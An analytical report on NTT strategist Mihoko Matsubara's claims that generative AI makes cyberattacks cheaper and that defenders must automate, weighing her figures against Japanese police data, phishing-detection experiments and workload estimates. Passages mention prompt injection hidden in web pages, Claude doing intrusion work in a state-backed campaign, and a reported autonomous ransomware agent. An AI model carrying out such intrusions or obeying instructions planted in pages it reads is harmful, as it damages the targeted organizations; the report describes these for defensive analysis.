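# Mihoko Matsubara on artificial intelligence in cyber offense and defense

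## Matsubara's work and the argument about AI in cybersecurity

Mihoko Matsubara is Chief Cybersecurity Strategist at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. She writes and speaks about cyberattacks for executives, officials and the general public, and since 2023 she has often discussed generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. She argues that generative AI makes attacks easier to launch, and that network defenders, who already have more work than they can handle, must hand part of it to AI.

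Matsubara spent nine years at Japan's Ministry of Defense, as a foreign liaison officer according to SecurityWeek's interview *China’s Cyber Silence Is More Worrying Than Russia’s Noise*. She then took a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies on a Fulbright scholarship. According to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Mihoko Matsubara*, she was next a fellow at Pacific Forum CSIS in Honolulu, a cybersecurity analyst at Hitachi Systems, cybersecurity policy director at Intel in Tokyo, and then vice president and public sector chief security officer for Asia-Pacific at Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. From 2014 to 2018 she also sat on the Japanese government's committee on cybersecurity research and development policy, according to Lawfare's *Mihoko Matsubara*.

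She has written three books in Japanese. The first, which Shinchosha published in 2019, explains attackers, defenders and threat intelligence to business leaders. The second is about cyberwar in Ukraine, and the third, from September 2025, draws lessons from how Ukrainian infrastructure companies kept running under attack. The first two each won an award, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's profile *Ms Mihoko Matsubara*, which also lists a fellowship at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Her statements on AI are much less substantial than the books. They consist of forecasts of a few paragraphs, a conference talk and interview answers, and they rely mostly on other organizations' research for evidence.

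Matsubara's RSA Conference biography describes her job at NTT as "public advocacy", sharing NTT's and Japan's work on cybersecurity through publications and talks. According to New America's *Mihoko Matsubara*, she also conveys "Japanese or industry's perspectives" to academics, companies and governments. In Food Digital's *NTT Q&A*, Matsubara says that many people worry about cyberattacks without knowing the technical side, and that she explains the threats to them with statistics and examples, avoiding jargon.

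Matsubara's employer, NTT, also sells security. The website that carries NTT DATA's *Cyber frontiers collaborative thinking for pressing cybersecurity challenges* lists cybersecurity among that group company's services. NTT docomo Business' *国内外の生成AIセキュリティの最新動向 & AIガードレール製品「chakoshi」のご紹介* (2026) presents the group's "AI guardrail" product, chakoshi, which is software that screens what goes into and comes out of an AI system. Advice that defenders need AI therefore favors a market in which NTT sells. Many of the figures Matsubara cites also come from security vendors, including McAfee, SentinelOne and Vectra AI. In the Food Digital interview, she also recommends data backups and limits on what each user can access, neither of which requires AI. These commercial interests don't make her argument wrong, but they are a reason to check who produced each figure and how.

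### Terms

The vocabulary below recurs in Matsubara's statements and in the evidence for and against them. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request | A chatbot drafts a polite business email in Japanese for someone who speaks none |
| Phishing | Messages or websites that pose as a trusted party to steal passwords, money or data | A copy of a bank's login page records what customers type |
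| Business email compromise (BEC) | Fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment | A false "supplier" asks the accounts office to pay the next invoice into a new account |
| Ransomware | Malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment | A brewery cannot open its order files until it pays or restores a backup |
| Deepfake | An AI-made image, voice or video that imitates a real person | A cloned voice of the chief executive orders a transfer by telephone |
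| Disinformation | False content spread on purpose to mislead the public | A fabricated recording of a candidate circulates the day before a vote |
| Security operations center (SOC) | The team that watches an organization's systems for signs of attack | A night-shift analyst notices a login from an unexpected country |
| Triage | Sorting security alerts to decide which need a human's attention | The analyst closes nine alerts as harmless and investigates the tenth |
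| Threat intelligence | Information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps defenders prepare | One bank warns others about web addresses that a criminal group uses |
| Precision and recall | Precision is the share of alarms that are right; recall is the share of real cases that are caught | Of 18 fake sites a filter catches 9, and it also flags 1 real site: precision is 90%, recall 50% |
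| Active cyber defense | In Japan, government powers to detect and disrupt serious cyberattacks before they do their damage | Officials disable a server that attackers are about to use against a power company |
| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which a person directs or approves what an automated system does | Software proposes to block an account and an analyst confirms |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people | One system could do the office work of a lawyer, an engineer and an accountant |

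### The argument in outline

Matsubara has never published the argument in a single work. Readers have to piece it together from short statements, some of which came from colleagues or NTT's press office, so it matters who said what.

A phishing campaign needs a believable message in the victim's language and usually a website that resembles a real one, while other attacks need working malicious code. Attackers used to need the skill to make these themselves or the money to pay someone who could. Generative AI can draft all of them on request. Matsubara told Food Digital that it "has lowered the bar for adversaries to launch cyberattacks", which is a claim about skill and effort. In unsigned forecasts for 2024, NTT (2023) predicted that AI would also reduce the cost of attacks by automating the steps in them.

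If attacks take less effort, more people should carry them out, and more often. In NTT (2024), a collection of individually signed forecasts, Matsubara expected more ransomware, phishing and business email compromise in 2025, and expected deepfake scams to spread to Japan. It is less clear whether the attacks will also get better, and forecasts within NTT differed. David Beabout, chief information security officer of NTT Security Holdings, predicted in the same collection that weaker attackers would improve quickly and newcomers would join them, but that the attacks might be no more sophisticated than before. John Petrie, an adviser to NTT's global security chief, expected intruders to become harder to detect and to succeed 80% of the time, but gave no source for that figure. Matsubara's conclusion does not really depend on Petrie being right, because an analyst who has to check every suspicious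 message has more work when there are more of them, however crude they are.

The premise about overwork concerns only defenders. Matsubara has cited surveys on burnout and an estimate of what American security operations centers spend on manual triage, and she wrote in the December 2024 forecast that without AI "more defenders would suffer stress and burnout", which would benefit attackers. The premise would support some automation even if no criminal had ever used a language model. NTT's own practice supports this point. Matsubara told Food Digital that the company has used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, for about a decade to spot unusual behavior on networks. Generative AI is a recent addition to those tools.

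She therefore concludes that defenders must automate "at least partially". The tasks she lists are analyzing logs (records of computer activity) and phishing, detecting threats, analyzing behavior and drafting incident reports. Her conclusion follows only if the tools are accurate enough on an organization's real traffic and save more work than they create, since somebody has to check their alarms and deal with what they miss. Her main evidence is a 2023 test in which NTT Security used OpenAI's GPT-4 to tell phishing sites from legitimate ones. The test covers one of the listed tasks and measures accuracy, not hours saved. She also uses the phrase "no choice" twice in the Food Digital answer, which leaves out other ways to relieve an overworked team, such as hiring or reducing useless alerts.

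One qualification appears in the December 2024 forecast. Matsubara advised organizations to look for a centralized platform, so that analysis and workflow run smoothly, and in the next sentence warned them against depending too much on a single vendor. Her example was the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The two pieces of advice are in tension. A central platform saves labor because everything passes through it, but that also means its failure stops everything. Matsubara does not say how an organization should balance the two, or how much convenience it should give up for a second supplier.

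### How the statements changed between 2023 and 2026

The wording has become stronger over time. In NTT's forecasts for 2024, published on November 9, 2023, the passages on cheaper attacks and on AI as a remedy for staff shortages were the company's words. Matsubara's accompanying quotation was milder. She said criminals and state actors were already using generative AI to create phishing campaigns, write malicious code and look for vulnerable systems, while security professionals had found it "helpful to automate some tasks". She did not mention burnout or present automation as a necessity in the quotation.

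Matsubara added burnout to her argument about AI in early 2024, in the NTT article *What Are the Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Cybersecurity?* The article is undated, but she treats the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice as past and that year's elections as still to come. She now called the automation of repetitive tasks "crucial" because so many defenders were leaving their jobs. She was careful in her claims about attackers, writing that research "appears to suggest" that generative AI can make phishing websites or messages easier to create.

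Two of the article's other points came from Shinichi Yokohama, NTT's group chief information security officer, and Beabout, rather than from Matsubara. Yokohama raised the weaknesses of AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Beabout described generative AI as support for the human in the loop, provided someone has verified the model first.

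On April 11, 2024, Matsubara spoke at Upgrade 2024, an NTT Research event. The published summary of Matsubara's *Generative AI and the Cybersecurity Response* (2024) covers the same topics and adds one observation from NTT's own security training, where people were inclined to click on phishing emails written by generative AI. This observation concerns the quality of phishing emails, which the forecasts of rising volume don't address, but the summary includes no numbers and no comparison with emails written by people.

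In NTT's collection of forecasts for 2025, published on December 19, 2024, Matsubara first wrote that defenders "must adopt AI-powered threat detection and response", and said they should also use AI to collect and analyze threat intelligence. Detection and response goes well beyond the repetitive tasks in the early 2024 article, because it includes acting on an intrusion as well as noticing it. By then she could also cite more evidence, including arrests in China and Japan of people who had made ransomware with generative AI.

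Two interviews followed, probably within months of each other. The one in SecurityWeek most likely dates from autumn 2025, since it includes a forecast of 5G subscriber numbers for the end of that year and refers to recent lawsuits over chatbots and children's suicides. In it, Matsubara turned from defenders' workload to the longer term and argued that humans will have to stay in the loop if AGI arrives. She still supported automation, but with a limit that her earlier statements lack. She did not specify which decisions in a security operations center should stay with a person.

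The other interview, in Food Digital, treats the ransomware attack on the brewer Asahi as recent. Claims Journal (2025) reported on October 3, 2025, that the attack had happened that week, so the interview dates from that week or later. Matsubara makes the argument most forcefully in this interview. The cautious sentence about phishing from early 2024 is now an unqualified statement about cyberattacks in general, which she supports with a single figure, SentinelOne's estimate of the growth in phishing. Her answer omits the warning about dependence on one vendor.

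Trade magazines then reprinted the interview, which can make it look newer than it is. Matsubara's answer on AI appeared in Procurement Magazine (2026) in April and in Cyber Magazine (2026) in July. The July version still relies on the 2023 test of GPT-4 and still describes NTT's use of generative AI as "recently started". It is therefore poor evidence of her views at that time and no evidence of how newer models perform.

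By November 2026 NTT was making much the same case as a company. ケータイ Watch's *「AIによる攻撃はAIで守る」NTTが語るAI時代のサイバー防衛、ネットワークのセンサー化も* (2026), whose headline begins "Defend with AI against attacks by AI" in translation, reports that NTT is building AI-based defenses and plans to use its own network as a sensor for attacks. Two days earlier NTT had announced an AI technology that looks for weaknesses in software without sending the source code to an outside AI service, according to INTERNET Watch's *NTT、フロンティアAIに迫る脆弱性発見能力を持つソブリン型サイバーセキュリティAI技術を開発* (2026). Such a tool would reduce an organization's dependence on outside AI companies, which is close to the risk Matsubara raised in 2024, but its customers would then depend on NTT.

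## Incident reports and industry figures on AI-assisted attacks

Matsubara supports the claim about attackers with a handful of cases and four percentages. The cases show that people have used AI to commit crimes. The percentages, which should measure how much AI helps them, are much weaker evidence.

### Crimes in which AI played a part

In her December 2024 forecasts, published by NTT, Matsubara cited arrests in China in November 2023 and in Japan in May 2024 over ransomware made with generative AI. The Chinese group, which could already mount an attack, had attacked a company in Hangzhou and demanded a ransom. Its members reportedly used ChatGPT to improve their program. In the Japanese case, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had put malicious code together from chatbots' answers. Police knew of no victims, and he had apparently not used the program.

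The National Police Agency's *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), a review of 2025, describes more cases. A 17-year-old used generative AI to write a program that sent about 7.24 million commands to the server behind an internet café's app. The attack leaked members' data and disabled part of the app. A 36-year-old man used AI to rework a fake shopping site. An Indian fraud ring that posed as technical support used AI to pick targets, make pop-up warnings and translate into Japanese. The ring fits Matsubara's argument most closely, because it needed Japanese and used AI to translate. But nobody knows how many similar crimes went undetected, or whether these people would have managed without AI.

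The fraud at Arup, a British engineering firm, illustrates the quality of AI-assisted attacks more than their cost. In early 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals. Hong Kong police said the worker doubted the first message but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals prepared the attack for a single large target, so it is poor evidence that the number of attacks is rising.

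Matsubara reported that people clicked on AI-written phishing emails in NTT's own training. Those clicks also relate to the quality of the emails, but without a comparison group they can't show that AI made the emails more convincing.

### Where the four percentages came from

In *What Are the Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Cybersecurity?*, Matsubara credits SoSafe with the finding that hackers can create phishing messages at least 40% faster with generative AI. SoSafe, a German company that sells security training, published the figure in 2023. It came from the company's own writers of simulated phishing emails, so it concerns the time needed to draft a message. Faster drafting helps a fraudster who writes separately to each victim, but hardly matters to one who sends the same text to a million addresses.

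The second 40% figure is unrelated to the first. VIPRE, an email security company, reported in mid-2024 that AI had written 40% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages it detected. The count excludes messages that VIPRE's filters missed and those sent to other companies' customers. It also depends on VIPRE's ability to recognize AI writing, and short business emails contain no reliable sign of who or what wrote them. Even if the figure is right, it measures AI's share of the messages, not growth in their number. Criminals could have switched to chatbots without sending any more messages than before.

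McAfee's 77% comes from a 2023 consumer survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, including Japan. Matsubara wrote that 77% of AI voice scams "caused people and companies to lose money", but McAfee surveyed only individuals, and the 77% is the share of self-described victims who said they had lost money. That group probably excludes people who hung up and forgot about the call, as well as people who never realized the voice was cloned, so the success rate per call could be far lower.

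Matsubara told Food Digital that SentinelOne attributes a 1,265% increase in phishing to generative AI. The figure came from another company, SlashNext, whose *State of Phishing* report of October 2023 gave it as the growth in malicious phishing emails since the last quarter of 2022. SlashNext sold protection against phishing and counted what its own systems detected. The increase, to nearly fourteen times as many emails, could reflect more attacks, but also new customers, a better detector or an unusually quiet baseline quarter.

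OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the quarter SlashNext used as its starting point, and the causal claim rests entirely on that timing. Other changes over the following year could have produced a similar graph. To isolate AI's effect, SlashNext would have needed something like a count of emails shown to be written by AI, or a comparison with criminals who didn't use it.

Japan's surge in phishing has visible causes other than AI. A security firm quoted in The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) counted more than 500 million scam emails a month in 2025, up from 100 to 200 million earlier. Most of those aimed at Japan relied on a single Chinese-language crime tool, and the volume plunged around the Lunar New Year, apparently because the people behind them took a holiday. Criminals also had a new way to make money in 2025, using hijacked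 brokerage accounts to push up the price of shares they already owned. The National Police Agency recorded 316,414 reports that year of phishing emails impersonating securities firms. AI may have helped with any of this, but the growth could have happened without it.

### The forecasts for 2025 against Japanese records

Matsubara's December 2024 forecasts can be checked fairly well for ransomware and phishing, but much less well for BEC and deepfakes. The half-year counts below come from the National Police Agency's *令和６年上半期におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2024), The Japan Times (2025), Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026) and ThreatCluster's *Japan Faces Record Ransomware Attacks in H1 2026* (2026). The phishing row shows reports to an industry council, not emails sent.

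| | January–June 2024 | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware cases | 114 | 116 | 123 |
| Phishing reports | 633,089 | about 1,196,000 | about 731,000 |

Reported ransomware attacks in Japan rose to 226 in 2025, four more than in 2024, according to Jiji Press' *226 Ransomware Attacks Reported in Japan in 2025* (2026). The first half of 2026 then set a half-year record. If generative AI had enabled many newcomers to carry out ransomware attacks, one would expect a steeper rise than this, at least in the cases that victims report.

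It might not have, for several reasons. In the police survey of victims, more than 60% of intrusions came through VPN devices, the equipment that lets staff connect from outside, and infection through email attachments has become uncommon. Better phishing emails do little to help an attacker who enters through a VPN device. Criminals without much technical skill could also already rent ransomware from the gangs that develop it, in exchange for a share of the ransom, so attacks required little skill even before AI made them easier. The totals also depend on which gangs are active. Reports linked to Phobos and 8Base fell from 23 to one after an international police operation, while Qilin's share jumped.

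The forecast was right about phishing in 2025, when reports rose by about 43% to 2,454,297. Reports then fell by about 39% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. AI tools had not become worse, so the volume of phishing evidently depends on other things as well. Volume is also not a good measure of harm, since losses from internet-enabled fraud rose 45% to 176 billion yen over the same six months, according to MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026).

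Police counted 127 cases of business email compromise (BEC) in the first half of 2026, with losses of about 3.88 billion yen, as ThreatCluster reported, but figures for one half-year can't show a trend. Losses from a related crime, online banking fraud against companies, did grow. They reached around 4.7 billion yen in 2025, more than four times the previous year's amount, according to Xinhua's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026). One cause was voice phishing, in which a recorded message claims to come from the victim's bank and a human caller then asks for an email address. Neither step requires generative AI. In December 2025 criminals also began sending emails in the name of a company's president that moved the conversation to the messaging app LINE, according to the security company Trend Micro's review of the year, *AIの悪用が徐々に顕在化*.

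The forecast about deepfake scams is the least settled. Matsubara knew of just one Japanese attempt, in early 2023, when a criminal tried to combine BEC with a deepfake phone call. For 2025, Trend Micro lists fake IT workers who disguised themselves with deepfakes, as well as fake job interviews aimed at IT staff, and says that traces of AI accompanied these cases. These are deepfake fraud, but they involve jobs and access rather than a cloned executive ordering a payment, so they don't settle the forecast the way a Japanese case like Arup would.

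### Disinformation

Matsubara's two examples of disinformation had small effects. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and American share prices dipped for about ten minutes. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Biden won it anyway, and federal regulators later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

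From these she concluded that AI would "no doubt be used to influence campaigns" in that year's elections. She was right that it would be used, but it had less effect than many people feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them, for example where a campaign had used AI to translate a speech. They argued that much of the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found too little evidence to say that AI content had changed the American result, although it found that such content amplified existing falsehoods and inflamed debate. Neither study rules out small effects on opinion, because these are very hard to measure.

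Japanese police now treat large volumes of convincing AI-made disinformation as a risk to prepare for. But their example of false posts after disasters involves photographs from earlier earthquakes, which anyone can repost with a new caption without using AI.

### Whether "faster and cheaper" still fits in 2026

Most of Matsubara's evidence concerns messages. Hayato Sasaki, an analyst at Japan's incident response center JPCERT/CC, argued in a commentary for the defense ministry's research institute that the place to look for change is the work after a break-in (佐々木, 2026, *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策*). He points out that criminals had largely automated phishing and attacks on internet-facing devices before generative AI, but could not automate this later work. Every organization's network is different, so intruders need experienced people to explore it and avoid detection, and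 the shortage of such people has limited how many advanced campaigns a state can run.

Sasaki's main evidence is a campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. It involved about 30 organizations. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move deeper into the networks, while Claude did much of the work in between, including exploring the networks and documenting the results so that another operator could take over. In February 2026, Google reported more modest uses. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini model to help research targets, prepare deceptive approaches and develop tools, but the company saw no revolutionary change in malicious software.

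Sasaki credits the emphasis on scale to a specialist at NTT Security Japan, so the idea comes partly from Matsubara's own corporate group. He also points out that Claude made things up during the campaign, which casts some doubt on how effective it was, and that the more organizations an attacker tries, the more likely one of them is to notice.

Criminals may be moving the same way. In July 2026 researchers reported what they called the first autonomous ransomware, JADEPUFFER, according to Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026). An AI agent reportedly handled everything from the break-in to the ransom note and corrected its own failed steps within tens of seconds. This single reported case does not show how common such attacks are. Trend Micro, which sells security products that it says work at "machine speed", concludes that defenders need such protection.

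Japan's data protection regulator received 2,094 reports of data breaches between April 1 and October 16, 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Of the 2,094 reports, 830 arrived in the first 16 days of October. Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that the government announced emergency measures in November.

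Yutaka Sejiyama, a researcher at the security company Macnica, has "no doubt" that attackers used AI extensively, though he is "judging from the circumstances" (News On Japan, *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*). He suspects they used open-weight models, which users can download and modify, and whose use no AI company can monitor. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) reports that Tom Kellermann of Trend Micro's AI unit blames many of the attacks on established Russian-speaking gangs such as LockBit and Qilin. The two explanations are compatible, since established gangs can also use AI.

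A popular third explanation, given in News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, is that AI has removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. This makes sense for fraud, such as the Indian ring's, but is less convincing for intrusions because, as Sasaki notes, breaking into a network and moving through it basically requires no Japanese.

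The most careful account is 吉川 (2026), *サイバー攻撃者がAI利用で｢手間｣を減らす*. Takashi Yoshikawa, a malware analyst at Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, counted more than 60 publicly disclosed incidents in both August and September, nearly twice the monthly average for April to July. He warns that attacks may not have grown as fast as disclosures. News of other breaches led some organizations to check their systems and find older intrusions, and others announced small incidents that they might once have kept quiet. The regulator's count could be similarly distorted, because one breach at a cloud provider can affect many customers.

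Yoshikawa suspected AI because of the choice of victims. Attackers broke into a library's catalogue search and the seat management system of a sightseeing train, which hold little worth stealing. Nobody would have spent much effort on them, so such attacks had presumably become easier. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is better than a rising total, which could simply mean that attacks had become more popular. Police sensors provide similar evidence. Suspicious connection attempts, many of which are searches for weak systems, rose only 0.9% in 2025, but about 50% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

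The word "cheaper" therefore still fits, perhaps better than when Matsubara first made the argument. Her figures are about writing emails, but the word now applies to finding and entering vulnerable systems and, in a few documented campaigns, to the skilled work that follows. Yoshikawa found that attackers had largely used long-known kinds of flaw. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, likewise concluded that AI helps attackers work at scale but that outdated systems and weak security remain key factors.

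## Experiments and surveys on AI for defenders

Matsubara's main evidence that AI can help defenders is a 2023 phishing test by NTT Security, which produced good results. But half of the sites in the test were phishing sites, a far larger share than in ordinary web traffic. There is much less evidence on workload, which the test did not measure.

### NTT Security's phishing test

Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT*, describe the system behind the figure, ChatPhishDetector. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically, opens an address in Google Chrome and follows any redirects. It saves the final address, a screenshot and the page's HTML, the code that defines what the page contains. The crawler waits until the page's scripts have run, because some phishing pages use scripts to hide their contents from security tools. The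 system then shortens the HTML to fit the models' limits and puts everything into a prompt with four subtasks:

1. Look for social engineering, meaning tricks that frighten or tempt the visitor, such as a fake virus warning or an unexpected prize.
2. Identify the brand and check whether the address really belongs to it.
3. Decide whether the site is phishing and explain why.
4. Give the answer in a fixed format, with a risk score from 0 to 10, the brand name, and a true or false value for each of two questions: is this phishing, and is the domain name suspicious?

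The system classifies a site as phishing if either value is true. In one example, a copy of Amazon's sign-in page was on a domain named after a college. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, recognized Amazon's design, detected that the address was unrelated to Amazon, and returned "true" for both values. The rule makes misses less likely, but one wrong "true" is enough to cause a false alarm. For instance, the system flagged cloudflare.net, which belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, because the model associated the company with cloudflare.com.

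Koide and colleagues collected 1,000 phishing sites in March and April 2023 from two public databases and from Twitter posts. The sites imitated 147 brands in 22 languages. For comparison, they used 236 home and login pages of brands that phishers imitate and 764 other popular sites. Accuracy in the table is the share of all 2,000 sites that a model judged correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
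|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 93.2% | 95.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 89.1% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1% | 78.4% | 66.4% |

For the two Gemini models, this report swaps the precision and recall values that Koide and colleagues print. They appear to have reversed them by mistake, because their accuracy figures, and the 7 false alarms and 211 misses they report for Gemini Pro Vision, fit only the swapped values.

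Matsubara told Food Digital that GPT-4 was more than 98% accurate at detecting phishing sites and GPT-3.5 was 86.7% accurate. The GPT-4 figure is right, but 86.7% is GPT-3.5's recall, and its accuracy was 92.6%. The mistake roughly doubles the gap between the models, from about 6 percentage points to about 12. It also hides that GPT-4's advantage was in missing fewer phishing sites, 16 compared with GPT-3.5's 133, as the two models were equally precise.

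GPT-4's accuracy fell to 87.2% when it had only the page's address and a simpler prompt. With the full prompt, it detected all 172 phishing sites that did not closely resemble the real sites they imitated. Such sites are hard to detect with tools that compare a page's appearance with the original.

There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The phishing sites came from lists of sites that people had already noticed, and the researchers kept only those that showed a known brand or an obvious trick. The legitimate sites were mostly famous, with addresses that a language model can probably recognize. Koide and colleagues also warn that the models had no information about services launched after September 2021, that answers can change from one run to the next, and that a phishing page could contain hidden instructions to the model. Newer models will have more recent information, but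 that alone doesn't solve the last two problems.

### From 98.7% precision to 7%

GPT-4V raised 13 false alarms on 1,000 legitimate sites, a rate of 1.3%. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false if the system checks far more legitimate sites than phishing sites. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sites through it and 100 of them are phishing. The system would catch nearly all of the 100, but it would also flag about 1,300 of the 99,900 legitimate sites. Only about 100 of the 1,400 alarms would be correct, so precision would fall to 7% even though the model's error rates had not changed.

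The table compares the test with this example and with a queue of sites that employees have reported as suspicious. The site counts in the last two columns are invented.

| | NTT's test | Reported sites | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites checked | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Phishing sites among them | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Phishing sites caught | 996 | 199 | about 100 |
| False alarms | 13 | 10 | about 1,300 |
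| Precision | 98.7% | 95% | 7% |

The last column is better for triage than it looks, because an analyst would find one phishing site in every 14 alarms, compared with one in every 1,000 sites without the tool. But nobody was going to inspect 100,000 sites by hand, so the tool gives the team 1,400 new alarms, or about 117 hours of work at five minutes each. The company could instead let the system block sites automatically, but this would cut off its staff from about 1,300 legitimate ones.

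The tool is therefore much better suited to the queue of reported sites, since somebody has to check those anyway. Even there, 95% may be too high, because legitimate sites that people report probably look odder than the popular sites tested. Koide and colleagues suggest giving the model a list of known legitimate addresses, which should help prevent errors like the one over cloudflare.net.

The smaller queue is also cheaper and faster to check. GPT-4V took about 25 seconds and cost about 18 cents per site at the time, so checking 100,000 sites one after another would have taken 29 days and cost almost $18,000. Prices and speeds have changed since then, but a newer model would still need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be correct in this example.

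### The 2026 trial of security tasks

In July 2026, a group of trainees at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) published *セキュリティ業務への生成AI活用可能性検証レポート*, which tested generative AI on three security tasks. The IPA is a government-affiliated body that trains security staff for industry, but the report represents the trainees' views, not the agency's. The trainees compared five unnamed models: one leading American cloud model, plus two American and two Japanese models that ran on their own hardware.

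The first task was to spot suspicious emails. The trainees used another language model to invent 500 emails to a fictional company, half of them suspicious. The cloud model and the newer American local model caught all 250 suspicious emails and wrongly flagged only 5 and 3 legitimate ones, respectively. The Japanese models, both from late 2024, missed 29% and 34% of the suspicious emails. The trainees tried 24 versions of the prompt and reported each model's best result, which raises all of the scores somewhat.

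They then tested the models on 41 real suspicious emails. The two models with perfect recall on the invented emails missed 4 and 5 of these, while one of the Japanese models missed only one. The sample is too small to establish which model is best, but the results are a reason for caution about invented test data, particularly as many of the real emails were on academic subjects that had little to do with the fictional company.

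The trainees also estimated how the AI would affect workload. They imagined a company with 10,000 employees and a million incoming emails a day, of which an ordinary mail filter flags 420,000. If the AI rechecked those, it would clear about 415 legitimate emails that the filter had flagged by mistake, or about 0.1% of the flagged emails. An accurate model saves very little work here because the filter already makes few such mistakes.

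They also considered replacing the filter entirely with the AI. The cheaper of the two best models would cost about 19,000 yen a day, compared with 160,000 yen for the filter. But the trainees' figures imply about 580,000 legitimate emails a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would wrongly flag about 7,000 of them, compared with the trainees' estimate of 420 for the filter. Checking or releasing the wrongly flagged emails could use up much of the saving.

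For the second task, the models had to identify which of 100 reports about vulnerabilities and attacks affected a company with 15 listed products. Matsubara wanted AI to do similar threat intelligence work in her December 2024 forecast. The cloud model found 96% of the relevant reports, and 91% of those it selected were relevant. The best local model found all the relevant reports, but 85% of those it selected were relevant. The other three did much worse, and one found just 12% of the relevant reports. Four of the five models, including one of the Japanese ones, did better on English reports than on Japanese ones, a drawback for a tool meant to help Japanese staff.

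The trainees estimated, without timing anyone, that AI would cut this job from an hour a day to 15 minutes. They assumed that software would collect the reports overnight, saving 30 minutes, and that checking the AI's answers would take 15 minutes instead of 30. Two thirds of the saving therefore comes from automatic collection, which the trial did not test and which may not need generative AI. The estimate also leaves out upkeep, such as checking that the sources are still good.

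In the third task, the models revised the security strategies of five fictional companies after a new threat appeared. Two people graded each draft from 1 to 5, where 4 meant usable after minor corrections. The cloud model averaged 4.3 and the best local model 3.8. The trainees estimated that a revision would take 116 hours instead of 200, again based on assumptions about each step.

Matsubara's list of tasks to automate is longer than the list of tasks in these two studies.

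| Task Matsubara would automate | Closest test | Estimated effect on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing analysis | NTT's websites; the IPA trainees' emails | About 0.1% fewer flagged emails to check |
| Threat intelligence | The trainees' 100 reports | From 1 hour a day to 15 minutes |
| Drafting incident reports | The trainees' strategy drafts, a rather different kind of document | From 200 hours to 116 for each strategy revision |
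| Log analysis, threat detection and behavioral analysis | None | None |

The bottom row contains much of a security operations center's daily work. False alarms are likely to be worst there, because logs record enormous numbers of harmless events for each attack. NTT's older machine-learning tools already do some of this work, and a phishing test can't show that generative AI improves on them.

### Burnout and staff shortages

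In *What Are the Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Cybersecurity?*, Matsubara supported the labor side of her argument with a forecast by the research company Gartner that nearly half of cybersecurity leaders would change jobs by 2025, and that a quarter would move to completely different roles because of stress. The forecast concerned leaders, who spend little of their day sorting alerts, so software that closes alerts faster wouldn't do much for a security chief worn out by budget fights and responsibility for breaches. In the later Food Digital interview, she still warned of burnout but gave no newer figure.

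The second figure, which Matsubara cited in NTT's forecasts for 2025, is closer to the analysts' work. Vectra AI estimated that American security operations centers spend $3.3 billion on manual triage. AI could remove only part of that cost. The phishing example shows why that part may be small. If the tool raises many false alarms, people still have to sort them.

The third figure comes from the 2023 report *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, in which 64% of respondents thought generative AI had increased the value of their security research. Matsubara calls them cybersecurity professionals. The report comes from Bugcrowd, a company that connects organizations with hackers authorized to look for flaws in their systems. These hackers choose their targets and can stop when they like, unlike defenders who watch alerts on a night shift. Their opinion is evidence that AI is useful for research, but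 it isn't evidence about burnout among defenders.

There is better evidence that defenders have too much to do. The IPA trainees cite a Microsoft figure that security operations centers never investigate about 42% of their alerts. They also cite figures from smaller security companies that about 70% of analysts feel overwhelmed and about 28% of those in the United States leave each year. These companies sell security products, but their figures are at least about defenders.

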